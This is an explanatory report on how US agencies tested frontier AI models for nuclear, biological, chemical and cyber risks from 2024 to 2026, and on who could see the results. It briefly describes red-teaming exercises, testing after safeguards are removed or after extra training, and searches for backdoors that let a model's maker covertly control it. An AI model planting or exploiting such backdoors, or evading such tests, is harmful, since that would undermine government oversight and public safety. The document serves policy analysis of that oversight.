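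The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, to prepare Claude for government use.

The setting matters because a weapons specialist can reveal secrets through her questions, even if the model's answers are useless. If she asks an ordinary chatbot whether a certain thickness of metal would work in a bomb, anyone who reads the company's records learns that this thickness is worth asking about. Inside a protected government system, she can ask more freely, and any Restricted Data the model produces stays off the company's servers.

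Anthropic did not publish the findings, because they were sensitive. It is less clear how much the company itself learned. It told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. It must therefore have expected to learn something useful to them, though this could have been mostly about how to run such a test. NNSA staff could not lawfully have told Anthropic employees without nuclear clearances which of Claude's answers revealed real weapons secrets.

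Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that NNSA staff red-teamed the company's models for a year before the two began developing protections together. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, Anthropic used a list of nuclear risk indicators from the NNSA to build a filter for conversations with Claude in 2025. Such a list can help a company recognise a worrying conversation without revealing which of the model's answers were right.

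The public learned even less. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios why the government needed to test whether AI output could pose nuclear or radiological risks, but she did not discuss the results. Readers in November 2024 therefore could not tell whether Claude's answers had seriously alarmed the testers or contained nothing beyond what is in an encyclopaedia.

### The August 2024 agreements

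AISI announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the institute access to the company's major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to measure the models' capabilities and reduce their risks.

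These memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so a company could presumably have stopped cooperating without a penalty. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the deal and said it was important for such testing to happen at the national level.

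The text of the two agreements does not appear to be public, so NIST's announcement is the best guide to their terms. NIST did not say there whether AISI could let other US agencies use the models or read the results. The only other government body with a role was the UK AI Safety Institute, which would help AISI suggest safety improvements to the companies.

The agreements may still have allowed sharing. The law already favours it, so AISI's lawyers might have thought a special term unnecessary. But the companies could have insisted on a confidentiality clause that made sharing harder. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had renegotiated both agreements by May 2026, and by then NIST was saying publicly that evaluators from across government could take part in tests.

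NIST's announcement also did not mention the companies' own red-team results, which BIS was collecting. For a few months, BIS was collecting developers' reports without testing their models, while NIST, also part of the Commerce Department, had agreements to test the models but no announced right to the reports. Neither BIS's proposed rule nor NIST's announcement mentioned any exchange between the two offices.

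The UK AI Safety Institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024 and gave the results to AISI, its US counterpart, under an agreement between the two institutes, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. AISI reached its own agreement with Anthropic about two months later. NNSA staff later tested the same model, but Axios did not report whether they gave AISI anything.

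AISI may well have known more about the British tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than about another US department's tests. The US and British institutes had agreed to work together, and their results were probably unclassified. Many of the NNSA's results could have gone only to people with nuclear clearances.

### Comparing the two approaches

The main advantage of compulsory reports is that they don't depend on a company's goodwill. BIS could question every developer above the threshold, and under its regulations a company could not use a nondisclosure agreement with someone else as a reason to refuse. The NNSA's pilot covered the models of one company that had agreed to take part, and a careless developer is probably among the least likely to volunteer.

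BIS relied on what the companies reported. If a developer had tested its model with easy questions and concluded that it was harmless, BIS could have asked for more detail, but it would still have had only the developer's account of its own test. NNSA staff could question Claude themselves, and they knew things about nuclear weapons that Anthropic's testers were not authorized to know.

The NNSA's approach would be harder to copy for biology. No single agency holds most of the relevant knowledge, since much of it is in universities and published papers. A company can also hire virologists to test its model, so its own results on biology are likely to be more informative than its results on nuclear weapons.

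The approaches also create different problems for passing findings from the agency that first receives them to others. The NNSA's findings started with people who could understand them, but those people could not freely share them with AISI, the White House or the company. BIS probably needed outside help to interpret what it received, but could have got it more easily because "confidential" in its rules does not mean classified, as it explained in 2015. A virologist at NIH could have read an ordinary survey answer without a security clearance if someone at BIS had sent it to her.

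The voluntary work outlasted the reporting duty. In November 2024 Axios thought it unclear whether the government's testing partnerships would survive the change of president, but the NNSA and Anthropic were still working together the following August, seven months after the duty ended, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Trump could end the duty with a signature because it rested on an executive order. A law passed by Congress would have been much harder to remove. After the duty ended, developers that had no agreement with AISI or the NNSA no longer had to send Commerce their red-team results.

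## October 2024: a presidential memorandum divides the work among agencies

On 24 October 2024, two months after AISI announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, President Biden divided the testing of AI models among several agencies. Section 3.3 of his *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, is the fullest public statement of who in the government should receive the results. President Trump rescinded it in June 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

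Biden could give orders to agencies but not to the companies, so all testing of their models under section 3.3 was voluntary. He also offered no new money, so agencies had to do the work with whatever Congress gave them. The memorandum has a classified annex on subjects such as adversaries' use of AI. The annex may include further instructions on sharing results, so agencies may have received orders on points that the public text leaves out.

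### Who tests for what

AISI kept the role it had taken on in August. Biden made it the government's primary point of contact for developers who volunteered a model for testing, before or after release, and told it to lead the unclassified tests before release. These would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, a model's ability to act on its own and, where appropriate, risks to privacy and civil rights. A senior official called the memorandum "a formal charter" for the institute, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) reported that ITI, a trade association for technology companies, praised AISI's prominent role.

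Biden assigned nuclear risk to the Energy Department instead of AISI. By 21 February 2025, 120 days after the memorandum, the department, working mainly through the NNSA, was to "seek to develop" a way of testing models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks. This required facilities for classified and unclassified tests, automated tests that the department would keep up to date, and a way for human testers to question a model.

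It also needed the technical and legal means to move models, including companies' proprietary ones, into these facilities quickly and securely. This may have been the hardest part, because a company would want to know where its model's weights were going and who would be responsible if they leaked.

By 22 April 2025, the NNSA was supposed to be able to finish an initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model at the right level of classification. It would test the model largely as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might make it better at the task. Someone who stole the model could give it the same training, so testing only the original version might make the model look safer than it was.

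The memorandum also gave the NSA's AI Security Center 120 days to develop fast classified tests of how much a model could help with cyberattacks. AISI was testing for cyber risks too, but without classified information. For example, AISI could give a model hacking puzzles from public competitions, while the NSA could presumably compare the model's methods with those it had seen foreign governments use.

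Biden gave no single agency the lead on classified chemical and biological testing. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and AISI were to jointly write a plan for these tests by 22 May 2025, after consulting the Defense Department and others. Energy would then set up a pilot project by 21 July to provide experts and facilities. Homeland Security would supply information on threats, help to interpret results and advise other agencies on how to reduce the risks. This division was more even than in the summary by Parrish and colleagues, who described Homeland Security as responsible for chemical and biological threats.

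The plan had to cover how to keep others from mistaking the tests for weapons development. This is difficult in biology because testers who want to know whether a model can make a virus more dangerous may have to ask it to do so and judge whether the design would work. A foreign government that learned of this might reasonably wonder whether the United States was breaking the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons.

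Biden gave agencies 120 days to build nuclear and cyber tests but 210 days just to plan the classified chemical and biological ones. The NNSA had a head start because its staff had been testing Claude in a top secret system since April. No agency seems to have had a similar programme for biology.

Agencies could also keep testing models they were considering buying. Biden specified that AISI was not responsible for judging whether a model suited national security work, so a military office could assess a model for its own planning tools without involving the institute.

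### Who had to tell whom

These are the main exchanges of information in section 3.3. The dates come from counting forward from 24 October 2024.

| Sender | Recipient | Content | Deadline | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | National security adviser and the developer | Feedback on risks found in AISI's first tests, and on possible remedies | Probably before the model's release | Depends on companies volunteering models |
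| AISI | Other agencies | The same feedback | Probably before the model's release | "As appropriate" |
| Any agency that conducts or funds safety tests | AISI | Results of the tests | 30 days after the test ends | Rules on classified and controlled information |
| AISI, for any agency | The developer | A finding that a model could do significant harm to public safety, with recommendations | None | AISI is the "primary" channel, so perhaps not the only one |
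| AISI | The President, through the national security adviser | Summary of safety assessments, remedies and testing methods | 21 July 2025, then at least yearly | Summary only |
| AISI | Other agencies | The same report | 21 July 2025, then at least yearly | "As appropriate" |
| Energy | The President, through the national security adviser | Findings of each nuclear evaluation, recommended corrections and testing methods | 21 July 2025, then at least yearly | Summary only; no other recipient named |
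| Energy, Homeland Security and AISI | National security adviser | Plan for classified chemical and biological tests | 22 May 2025 | Contains no test results |
| Homeland Security | Agencies concerned | Threat information, and help with interpreting chemical and biological results | Continuing | Appears to cover classified tests only |

The most demanding rule gave agencies 30 days to send their safety test results to AISI. It applied to "all agencies" that conducted or funded such tests, so it would also have covered a university team working on a federal grant. AISI could then have compared the NSA's cyber results with its own, for example.

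But the exception for classified and controlled information is large. Many of the NNSA's nuclear results would be Restricted Data, which AISI's staff could not read without nuclear clearances. The NNSA could probably have met its duty by sending AISI a short summary, or perhaps by telling it only that a test had taken place.

It is also not entirely clear which tests the rule covered. It appears in a paragraph on classified testing for cyber, nuclear and radiological risks, so an agency with a biological result could have argued that the rule did not apply, although the words "all agencies" suggest that it did. It is unclear whether a test that an agency ran before buying a model counted as a safety test.

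The 30-day deadline also means that AISI might not receive the results until after the developer has released the model. If the NNSA received a model on 1 March and used all the time it had, it would finish its initial evaluation on 31 March and send AISI the results on 30 April. The NNSA could move faster or give a warning by telephone, but Biden did not require it to report alarming results sooner.

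AISI had much more freedom over what it passed on. It had to give feedback on its first tests to the developer and the national security adviser, who runs the National Security Council staff, but would share it with other agencies only "as appropriate". Federal orders often use this phrase, which normally leaves the choice to whoever carries out the order. If the NSA sent AISI a worrying cyber result, AISI did not have to forward it to CISA. The NSA could have told CISA directly, but did not have to. CISA's task in this part of section 3.3 was to help put AISI's guidance into practice.

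Biden's memorandum also gave AISI's lawyers a presidential instruction to cite if the institute wanted to share company secrets with other agencies. But agencies had to carry out the memorandum consistently with existing law, so the instruction could not override the Trade Secrets Act, if the act applied. AISI would also still have wanted to keep any promise of confidentiality it had made to the company.

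Section 3.3 gave much less attention to tests that the developers ran themselves. The yearly report to the President was to summarise assessments "conducted by or shared with" AISI, which would include any that a company had sent in. Otherwise, the section did not address who should see a company's own results, which could be very sensitive. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, a report on a model from February 2025, states that the company does not publish some of its findings on biological weapons but shares its complete assessment with its pre-release testing partners, which included AISI.

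### Warnings to the developer

Having one office carry warnings back to the company can reduce conflicting advice. A developer that hears separately from the NSA, Energy and Homeland Security may get three different recommendations and not know whether any of them is the government's official position. With AISI relaying the warnings, the agencies would have had to settle their differences first, or at least tell the company that they disagreed.

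This arrangement works less well for classified findings. If an NSA tester discovered that a model could carry out a classified method of attack, AISI might have had to pass on a warning that neither its own staff nor the developer's engineers could read in full. A warning without the details would be better than none, but the engineers would find it hard to fix the model without them.

The NNSA had already found a partial way around this problem. To protect nuclear secrets, it gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance", according to Anthropic. A metric might be the share of dangerous questions that a model answered correctly, with no indication of which ones. Anthropic could use it to see whether a new model answered a larger share than the last one. Anthropic seems to have received this information directly from the NNSA under a partnership that began in February 2024, eight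 months before Biden made AISI the primary channel.

### A biological finding

Suppose, for example, that in March 2025 AISI runs an unclassified test of an unreleased model. The testers use a harmless virus as a stand-in for a dangerous one. They find that the model helps people with no laboratory training complete a step that most amateurs fail, and they think the same help would work for a biological weapon.

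AISI had to tell the developer and the national security adviser. Strictly, this duty applied only to the tests of "at least two" models that Biden wanted by 22 April 2025, so it might not have covered a similar test a year later. He probably meant the feedback to arrive before the model's release, but the memorandum's wording could also mean that the remedies should be in place by then.

If AISI decides that the model could significantly harm public safety, it must also be the agency that passes the government's recommendations to the company. Biden set no test for that decision. AISI might ask the company to add a filter for questions about viruses or to delay the release, and the company could refuse.

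The President would learn of the finding from AISI's yearly report, though the first was not due until July 2025. In practice, the national security adviser could tell him the same day.

If the result seems to need classifying, the 2009 order on classified information also requires the tester to send it to an agency that can decide. Section 3.3 did not identify such an agency for biology. If officials classified the details, AISI could no longer share them with company staff who lack clearances, so it would make sense to consider what the company needs to know before asking for a decision.

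AISI may share the finding with the other agencies. Homeland Security could say whether any terrorist group was stuck at the step in question, but its duty to interpret results appears to cover only classified tests. The Energy Department's laboratories might be able to repeat the experiment. The intelligence agencies could look for signs that someone was already using a model this way, but the Director of National Intelligence had no stated right to the results. Biden did not specify who would decide which of these agencies to tell. Presumably AISI would, perhaps with advice from the national security adviser's staff.

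Biden addressed the memorandum to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, among others, and gave the department several jobs. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) says that the department and several other agencies were to support work, by 21 June 2025, on screening orders for synthetic DNA and on defences such as medical countermeasures. The department was also among the agencies that would help the National Science Foundation bring researchers and publishers together to agree on how to publish biological AI models safely.

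But Biden did not name the department as an author of the plan for classified biological tests or as a recipient of any result. It could take part only as one of the "other relevant agencies", and would hear of a finding only if AISI thought this appropriate. This is strange, given NIH's expertise and the department's part in responding to outbreaks. Developing a vaccine can take months or years, so an early warning would be very useful.

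Biden also did not address what an agency could do with a finding once AISI had shared it. The older rules would determine, for example, whether Homeland Security could pass a finding from AISI on to NIH. If the finding was unclassified, they would probably allow it unless AISI had limited who could read it.

### What the agencies did

Every fixed deadline in section 3.3 fell after Trump took office on 20 January 2025. The earliest, 21 February, applied to the NSA and the Energy Department. Biden had set tight deadlines because the technology was moving fast, according to Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024), but the people who would enforce them were about to leave.

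Trump soon told officials to end his predecessor's measures to regulate advanced models (Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). NSM-25 remained in force, so an official with a task due that spring had a valid order from the previous president but good reason to doubt that Trump wanted it done.

AISI met the target of testing two models before their release. It and its British counterpart tested the first, OpenAI's o1, before OpenAI released it on 5 December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* says the institutes gave OpenAI their findings before the release, but does not mention whether they also told the national security adviser. Both institutes tested the second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before Anthropic released it in February 2025. They had also tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment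 Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, but Anthropic released that model just before Biden signed the memorandum.

The o1 test drew on more agencies than section 3.3 required. Experts from the NSA and CISA helped AISI with the cyber tests, and experts from NIH and Homeland Security helped with biology. NIH is part of the health department, which was therefore involved within two months of the memorandum, even though Biden had given it no stated part in testing. By then AISI had set up the TRAINS Taskforce to put the memorandum into practice. It is less clear whether the outside experts read all of o1's answers or only helped to write the questions.

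AISI's tests found little cause for alarm. o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the earlier models, and did about as well as those models on multiple-choice questions about biological research. The testing therefore showed that agencies could work together when the results were ordinary, but it did not show how they would have handled alarming results.

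Anthropic gave AISI a copy of its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's capabilities, and used AISI's analysis when deciding which safeguards the model needed. AISI's work was especially useful on chemical weapons, because Anthropic did not run its own tests for them. According to its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic was still relying on chemical analysis from the two institutes when it released that model in May 2025.

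AISI also had until 22 April 2025 to issue guidance for developers on testing and managing risks. According to *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary by the law firm Covington, the guidance would build on a draft NIST published in July 2024 and explain, for example, how to measure whether a model could help with biological weapons and how to check that safeguards worked. Better guidance could have made developers' reports easier to compare.

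Some of the unclassified work on chemistry and biology continued under Trump. On 29 May 2025 NIST amended *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), a notice to possible contractors, who had until 17 June to respond. According to G2Xchange's copy of the notice, NIST wanted several contractors to help AISI test models before release and to coordinate with others doing similar assessments. AISI was therefore still looking for outside expertise more than a month after its deadline for testing two models.

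The NNSA also kept testing Anthropic's models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the filter it had built with the NNSA and the national laboratories told worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. But this partnership involved only one company and predated NSM-25, so it does not show that the NNSA could evaluate a model from any developer within 30 days, as Biden had wanted.

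The remaining tasks are much harder for an outsider to check. The NSA's cyber tests were classified, and the Energy Department's pilot project on chemical and biological testing was for classified work. Agencies were to send the plan for those tests to the national security adviser and the yearly reports to the President. Biden did not require agencies to publish any of this, so they could have finished every task on time without telling the public.

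## November 2024: the TRAINS Taskforce and the ten national laboratories

AISI launched the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November 2024, less than a month after President Biden divided AI testing among several agencies. AISI chaired the group, which was set up so that the agencies' testers could work together. If the NSA finds that a model is good at hacking into power stations, the taskforce is an obvious place to tell CISA and the Energy Department. But the government has published very little about how the group works, and almost nothing about which members may see a company's model or its test results.

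### Members and tasks

The taskforce included the Defense Department, with the NSA and the department's AI office, the CDAO; the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, with CISA; and NIH, from the health department. The CDAO became the Department of War Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to a Pentagon release quoted by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

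The announcement did not mention the FBI, which would investigate anyone who used a model to build a weapon, or the Treasury, which looks after the security of banks. The NSA was the only intelligence agency on the list.

NIST said the group would deal with nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks, the protection of critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more". Conventional military capabilities went beyond the tests that Biden had assigned to AISI. They might include whether a model could help a hostile army guide a swarm of cheap drones. The list didn't mention a model's ability to act on its own, which Biden had told AISI to test for, though "and more" could cover it.

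The members were to jointly develop new tests, carry out red-teaming exercises, and write assessments of the risks to national security. These tasks require very different amounts of sharing. For example, an NSA expert can help AISI write better hacking puzzles without seeing a company's model, but to take part in a red-teaming exercise, she would have to use the model and read its answers.

A joint risk assessment needs the most information. If a test shows that a model is good at attacking the equipment that controls water pumps, CISA may know how many towns use that equipment, and the NSA may know whether foreign hackers are already interested in it. The agencies could combine these facts to judge how serious the risk is. But the assessment would probably be classified because of the intelligence in it, even if the test was not, and some of the people who ran the test might then be unable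 to read it.

It is hard to tell how much the group has grown. In an update dated 4 May 2026, NIST said that more than ten agencies were taking part, but did not name them. Less than six weeks earlier, in slides for an outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) had listed essentially the same members as in 2024: CAISI, Homeland Security (including CISA), Energy, the Department of War, the NSA and NIH.

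Several agencies may have joined in April, or the slides may have shown only the main members. NIST may also have counted differently. There were eight original members if the CDAO, the NSA and CISA are counted separately from their departments, and well over ten if each laboratory is counted too. NIST said that the group had "continued to expand", so some of the growth is probably real. Without the names, an outsider can't tell whether the FBI or the Treasury is now a member.

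### What the laboratories bring

The Energy Department's copy of NIST's announcement lists all ten laboratories but not their roles in the taskforce. Their usual work is a good indication of those roles.

| Laboratory | Most relevant expertise |
|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Nuclear weapon design |
| Lawrence Livermore | Nuclear weapon design, defence against biological weapons, supercomputing |
| Sandia | Engineering of the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons, cybersecurity |
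| Savannah River | Processing of nuclear materials |
| Idaho | Nuclear reactors, security of industrial control systems |
| Oak Ridge | Supercomputing, nuclear materials |
| Argonne | Supercomputing, nuclear reactors |
| Pacific Northwest | Detection of nuclear, chemical and biological threats, security of the power grid |
| Brookhaven | Nuclear physics, safeguards against the diversion of nuclear material |
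| Lawrence Berkeley | Genetics, supercomputing |

The first three belong to the NNSA, as CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* notes, and work on nuclear weapons. The others can help with questions that arise before anyone has a weapon. For instance, a specialist at Savannah River could judge whether a model gives sound advice on handling radioactive material, and a geneticist at Berkeley could check a model's redesign of a microbe.

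The laboratories also have equipment that CAISI could not afford. In 2024 they operated four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), an agreement with the Commerce Department on AI testing. Testers need a lot of computing power to find out what a model could do after extra training, or to give it the same task thousands of times. The Energy Department also offered Commerce the use of classified cloud systems for testing.

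Livermore has since built the Mjölnir AI Testbed with the Energy Department's cybersecurity office. Utilities, laboratories and others in the energy sector can upload a model and attack it to see how easily someone could manipulate it or get it to leak information, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. The testbed mainly tests whether a model is safe to use in running the power grid, and would reveal little about whether the model could help someone attack the grid. FedScoop did not mention any connection with TRAINS.

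Taskforce members may not have the expertise to interpret a particular finding. Pacific Northwest sent Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Baweja told the laboratory that they could help determine whether models might pose risks to the public, and Hodas said the work could show which safeguards new models need. Both are well suited to a group that designs tests, but if the group received a strange result about a nerve agent, the two of them would presumably want to show it to a chemist at the laboratory and would have to know whether they were allowed to.

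Laboratories that belong to the taskforce may still keep what they know to themselves. *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (Sandia Lab News, 2025) reported that even the three weapons laboratories store their data separately. They built a prototype AI model through federated learning, in which each site trains the model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. The laboratories could handle test results similarly. Each could question a developer's model on its own system, send CAISI a score, and keep the transcripts.

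### Contractors and company secrets

Contractors run all ten laboratories for the Energy Department. For example, Battelle, a non-profit research organisation, runs Pacific Northwest, and the University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley. Because the Trade Secrets Act does not name these contractors, a developer has to rely on the laboratory's contract or on a separate agreement to protect its secrets.

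Energy and Commerce at least partly recognised this in their memorandum. Laboratory staff would take part in AI testing at the direction of Energy or the NNSA, and only as the laboratories' operating contracts allowed. The departments also expected to exchange companies' confidential information, in which case AISI's director, an Energy official and both departments' lawyers would negotiate "any agreement required to protect such information and limit its distribution".

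This is useful to a developer, but it isn't a guarantee. The developer is not a party to the memorandum, which is not legally binding even on the two departments. Either department could leave with 30 days' notice. The lawyers also decide whether a further agreement is required, and the memorandum sets no minimum terms for one.

Developers might worry most about what competitors could learn through the laboratories, which work with AI companies as well as testing their products. CSIS reported that Congress had given the Energy Department $150 million for the laboratories to build AI models in partnership with industry. A scientist could in principle examine one company's unreleased model for TRAINS and then work on a joint project with its rival, still knowing how the first model works. A laboratory can prevent this by assigning different people to the two jobs, and a developer would want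 that in writing.

The best time to ask is when the developer agrees to provide the model. Under the memorandum, Commerce would lead negotiations with companies over both departments' access, so a developer could set conditions for the laboratories without dealing with each one separately.

Commerce may already have negotiated access for Energy in 2024. The memorandum in which it agreed to do so was last signed on 22 August, a week before AISI, which is part of Commerce, announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's announcement of those agreements did not mention Energy, and the two departments did not announce their memorandum until 30 October. The companies' unpublished agreements may still have allowed the laboratories to use their models.

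### NIH's seat

NIH got a place in the taskforce even though Biden had given the health department no stated part in testing models. Its staff can interpret finished results, but they can also help improve a test if they join while the others are still designing it. For example, they can point out that a question about growing a virus is too easy because every student learns the answer, or that the test leaves out the hard step. They would also hear of a worrying result without anyone having to think of calling them.

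But NIH is a research agency, and other parts of the health department would have to act on a warning. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks outbreaks, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether people may use a new vaccine. NIST named neither as a member in 2024 or in its March 2026 slides, though one of them could be among the unnamed agencies it counted in May.

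NIH could probably tell the CDC about an unclassified finding, because preparing for outbreaks is a lawful government purpose, but not if CAISI had limited the finding to a list of people that left out the CDC. The need-to-know rule would make a classified finding harder to pass on.

NIH would face a similar problem with outside experts. It spends most of its budget on research at universities and other institutions, so the leading authority on a rare virus may well be a professor it funds. The grant does not make her a federal employee or entitle her to see an AI company's secrets. NIH could ask her a general question about the virus without mentioning the model, but she might then miss what was unusual about the model's answer.

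The health department's place in the centre's wider work is less secure. NIST's page for the centre lists the bodies it is supposed to coordinate its tests with, including Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies, but not Health and Human Services. The list is not exhaustive, and NIH was still a member of TRAINS in March 2026. But if a future director wanted a smaller group, NIH might be the easiest member to drop.

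### Who may see what

No charter or membership terms for TRAINS appear to be public. As of late November 2026, the only item about the taskforce in NIST's list of the centre's news was the 2024 announcement. Members may have agreed on detailed rules in private, or they may settle each case as it arises.

The memorandum between Energy and Commerce is the closest thing to published rules, though it covers only two of the departments and predates the taskforce by three months. It took effect in August 2024 and will expire in 2029 unless the departments renew it or end it sooner, according to Morgan Lewis' *Energy and Commerce Departments Sign Pact to Evaluate AI Safety* (2024), a law firm's summary. In August 2026 NIST signed another memorandum with Energy's Office of Science, but described it as covering the use of AI in research, such as designing new materials, not the testing of models.

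Energy and Commerce divided the testing much as Biden did two months later. Energy would lead all tests for nuclear and radiological threats and also run tests for chemical and biological ones, with or without classified information. Commerce would lead the unclassified tests on other subjects. Classified chemical and biological tests were a priority, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024).

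The departments agreed to share unclassified information fairly freely. NIST, Commerce, Energy and the laboratories could exchange it "as needed to fulfill the objectives" of the memorandum, and each department would tell the other about its red-teaming methods and results "as appropriate". They would mark sensitive material before sending it. Commerce would also put Energy in touch with foreign governments and private testing organisations, so the laboratories might receive findings from abroad through AISI.

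Energy promised much less on classified tests. It would brief Commerce staff on "classified outcomes and conclusions" if they had clearances and a need to know, and if Energy thought the briefing necessary and appropriate. It did not promise to show them the questions or the model's answers. AISI could therefore expect to learn that a model had failed a nuclear test, but might not see enough to check the laboratory's reasoning.

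Defense, Homeland Security and NIH do not appear to have published similar agreements with the institute. The general rules on sensitive information are the best guide for these agencies and for anything the memorandum leaves open.

They could prevent participants in a joint exercise from reading the report on it. A chemist from Pacific Northwest, a toxicologist from NIH and an analyst from Homeland Security might question a model about poisons together, and all three would see its answers. CAISI then writes up the exercise and, as a precaution, marks the report for federal employees only. The toxicologist and the analyst may read it, but the chemist may not because she works for a contractor, even if her question produced the most worrying answer. If officials classify the report, the toxicologist will lose access too unless he has a clearance and someone decides that he needs to see the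 report.

CAISI could avoid the first problem by attaching a list of the people allowed to read the report, including the contractors. This would suit a small taskforce well. But anyone who wanted to show the report to a colleague who wasn't on the list would have to ask CAISI first, and the list would need frequent updating as people changed jobs.

The NSA may have additional rules to follow. In late 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued interim guidance on AI models for the intelligence agencies. According to another law firm's summary, Hunton's *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders*, an agency counts as having "acquired" a model if it hosts the model or gets access that the general public does not have. Testing an unreleased model with its safeguards removed would seem to qualify. The NSA would then have to consider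 what it types into the model and how long it keeps the answers. These rules are meant to protect information about Americans and do little to protect a developer's secrets.

### Whether a developer can object

A developer has no general legal right to stop one federal agency from sharing the developer's information with another. Testing is voluntary, so the developer has the most power before it starts, when it can refuse to provide a model or set conditions. Once CAISI has the results, the developer would have to rely on whatever it wrote into the agreement.

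According to NIST's March 2026 slides, those agreements provided for "confidential sharing of evaluation results" to improve safeguards and develop better ways of testing. The phrase could refer to CAISI sharing its findings with the company, with other agencies, or with both.

The slides also gave the taskforce the broader goal of distributing findings to "key partners" in national security agencies "for use in their mission space". NIST did not name the partners or say whether they all belonged to the taskforce, or whether they would get full results or summaries.

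These purposes could conflict. A company might hand over a model without safeguards so that the government can help it find and fix dangerous behaviour. The NSA could learn from the same tests how useful the model would be for breaking into foreign networks, which is part of its mission but wouldn't improve the company's safeguards. Some developers would willingly help with this, but others would object strongly. If the agreements limit the use of results to safeguards and testing methods, CAISI would presumably need the company's permission to use them for anything else. If they don't, the company might never find out which agencies had received its results.

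## 2025 to May 2026: the institute becomes CAISI and signs new agreements

The Trump administration kept the institute that chaired the TRAINS Taskforce but renamed it and told it to focus more on competition with other countries. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that AISI would become CAISI. In July, the White House published an AI Action Plan that gave CAISI many tasks involving other agencies. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with five large developers. Officials were fairly clear about who should help CAISI test models but said much less about who would receive the results.

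### A new name and mostly the same job

Lutnick presented the change as a break with the Biden years. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had served as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that the office's main role appeared to be "more or less the same".

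CAISI remained the developers' main contact in the government and still depended on companies to volunteer their models. It also kept the lead on unclassified tests, where Lutnick wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's memorandum had also mentioned models that act on their own and risks to privacy and civil rights. CAISI could still test for those risks, since Lutnick was only giving examples, but its staff would have known his priorities.

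Most of the new work concerned other countries. CAISI would compare American models with those of adversaries, track the spread of foreign models, and look for backdoors, which are hidden ways for a model's maker to control it or make it misbehave. It would also argue abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. These tasks gave more officials a reason to want CAISI's results. A developer might give CAISI access to an unreleased model to find out whether it was dangerous, and CAISI could use the same tests to judge how far ahead of China the United States was.

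Lutnick told CAISI to work with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) on designing and running tests. He did not tell CAISI to send them the results, though an agency that helps run a test will see some of the results.

He also expected CAISI to collaborate regularly with BIS, the export control bureau that had collected developers' compulsory reports in 2024, but he did not say on what. CAISI could have helped BIS interpret any red-team results the bureau still held, but export controls on AI technology are at least as likely a subject.

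Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, remained in force for another year, and a commerce secretary can't cancel a president's instructions. Other agencies therefore still formally had 30 days to send the renamed institute their safety test results. Lutnick did not mention this duty in his statement. His list of tasks outlasted the memorandum, and almost the same list was still on NIST's page for the centre in November 2026.

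### CAISI's jobs in the AI Action Plan

In its plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House argued for testing American models because foreign adversaries will probably soon have models that pose the same risks. This reason applies however careful the American developers are. By this reasoning, the NSA would want to know that an American model can break into power stations even if its developer never releases it, because a Chinese model may be able to do the same a few months later.

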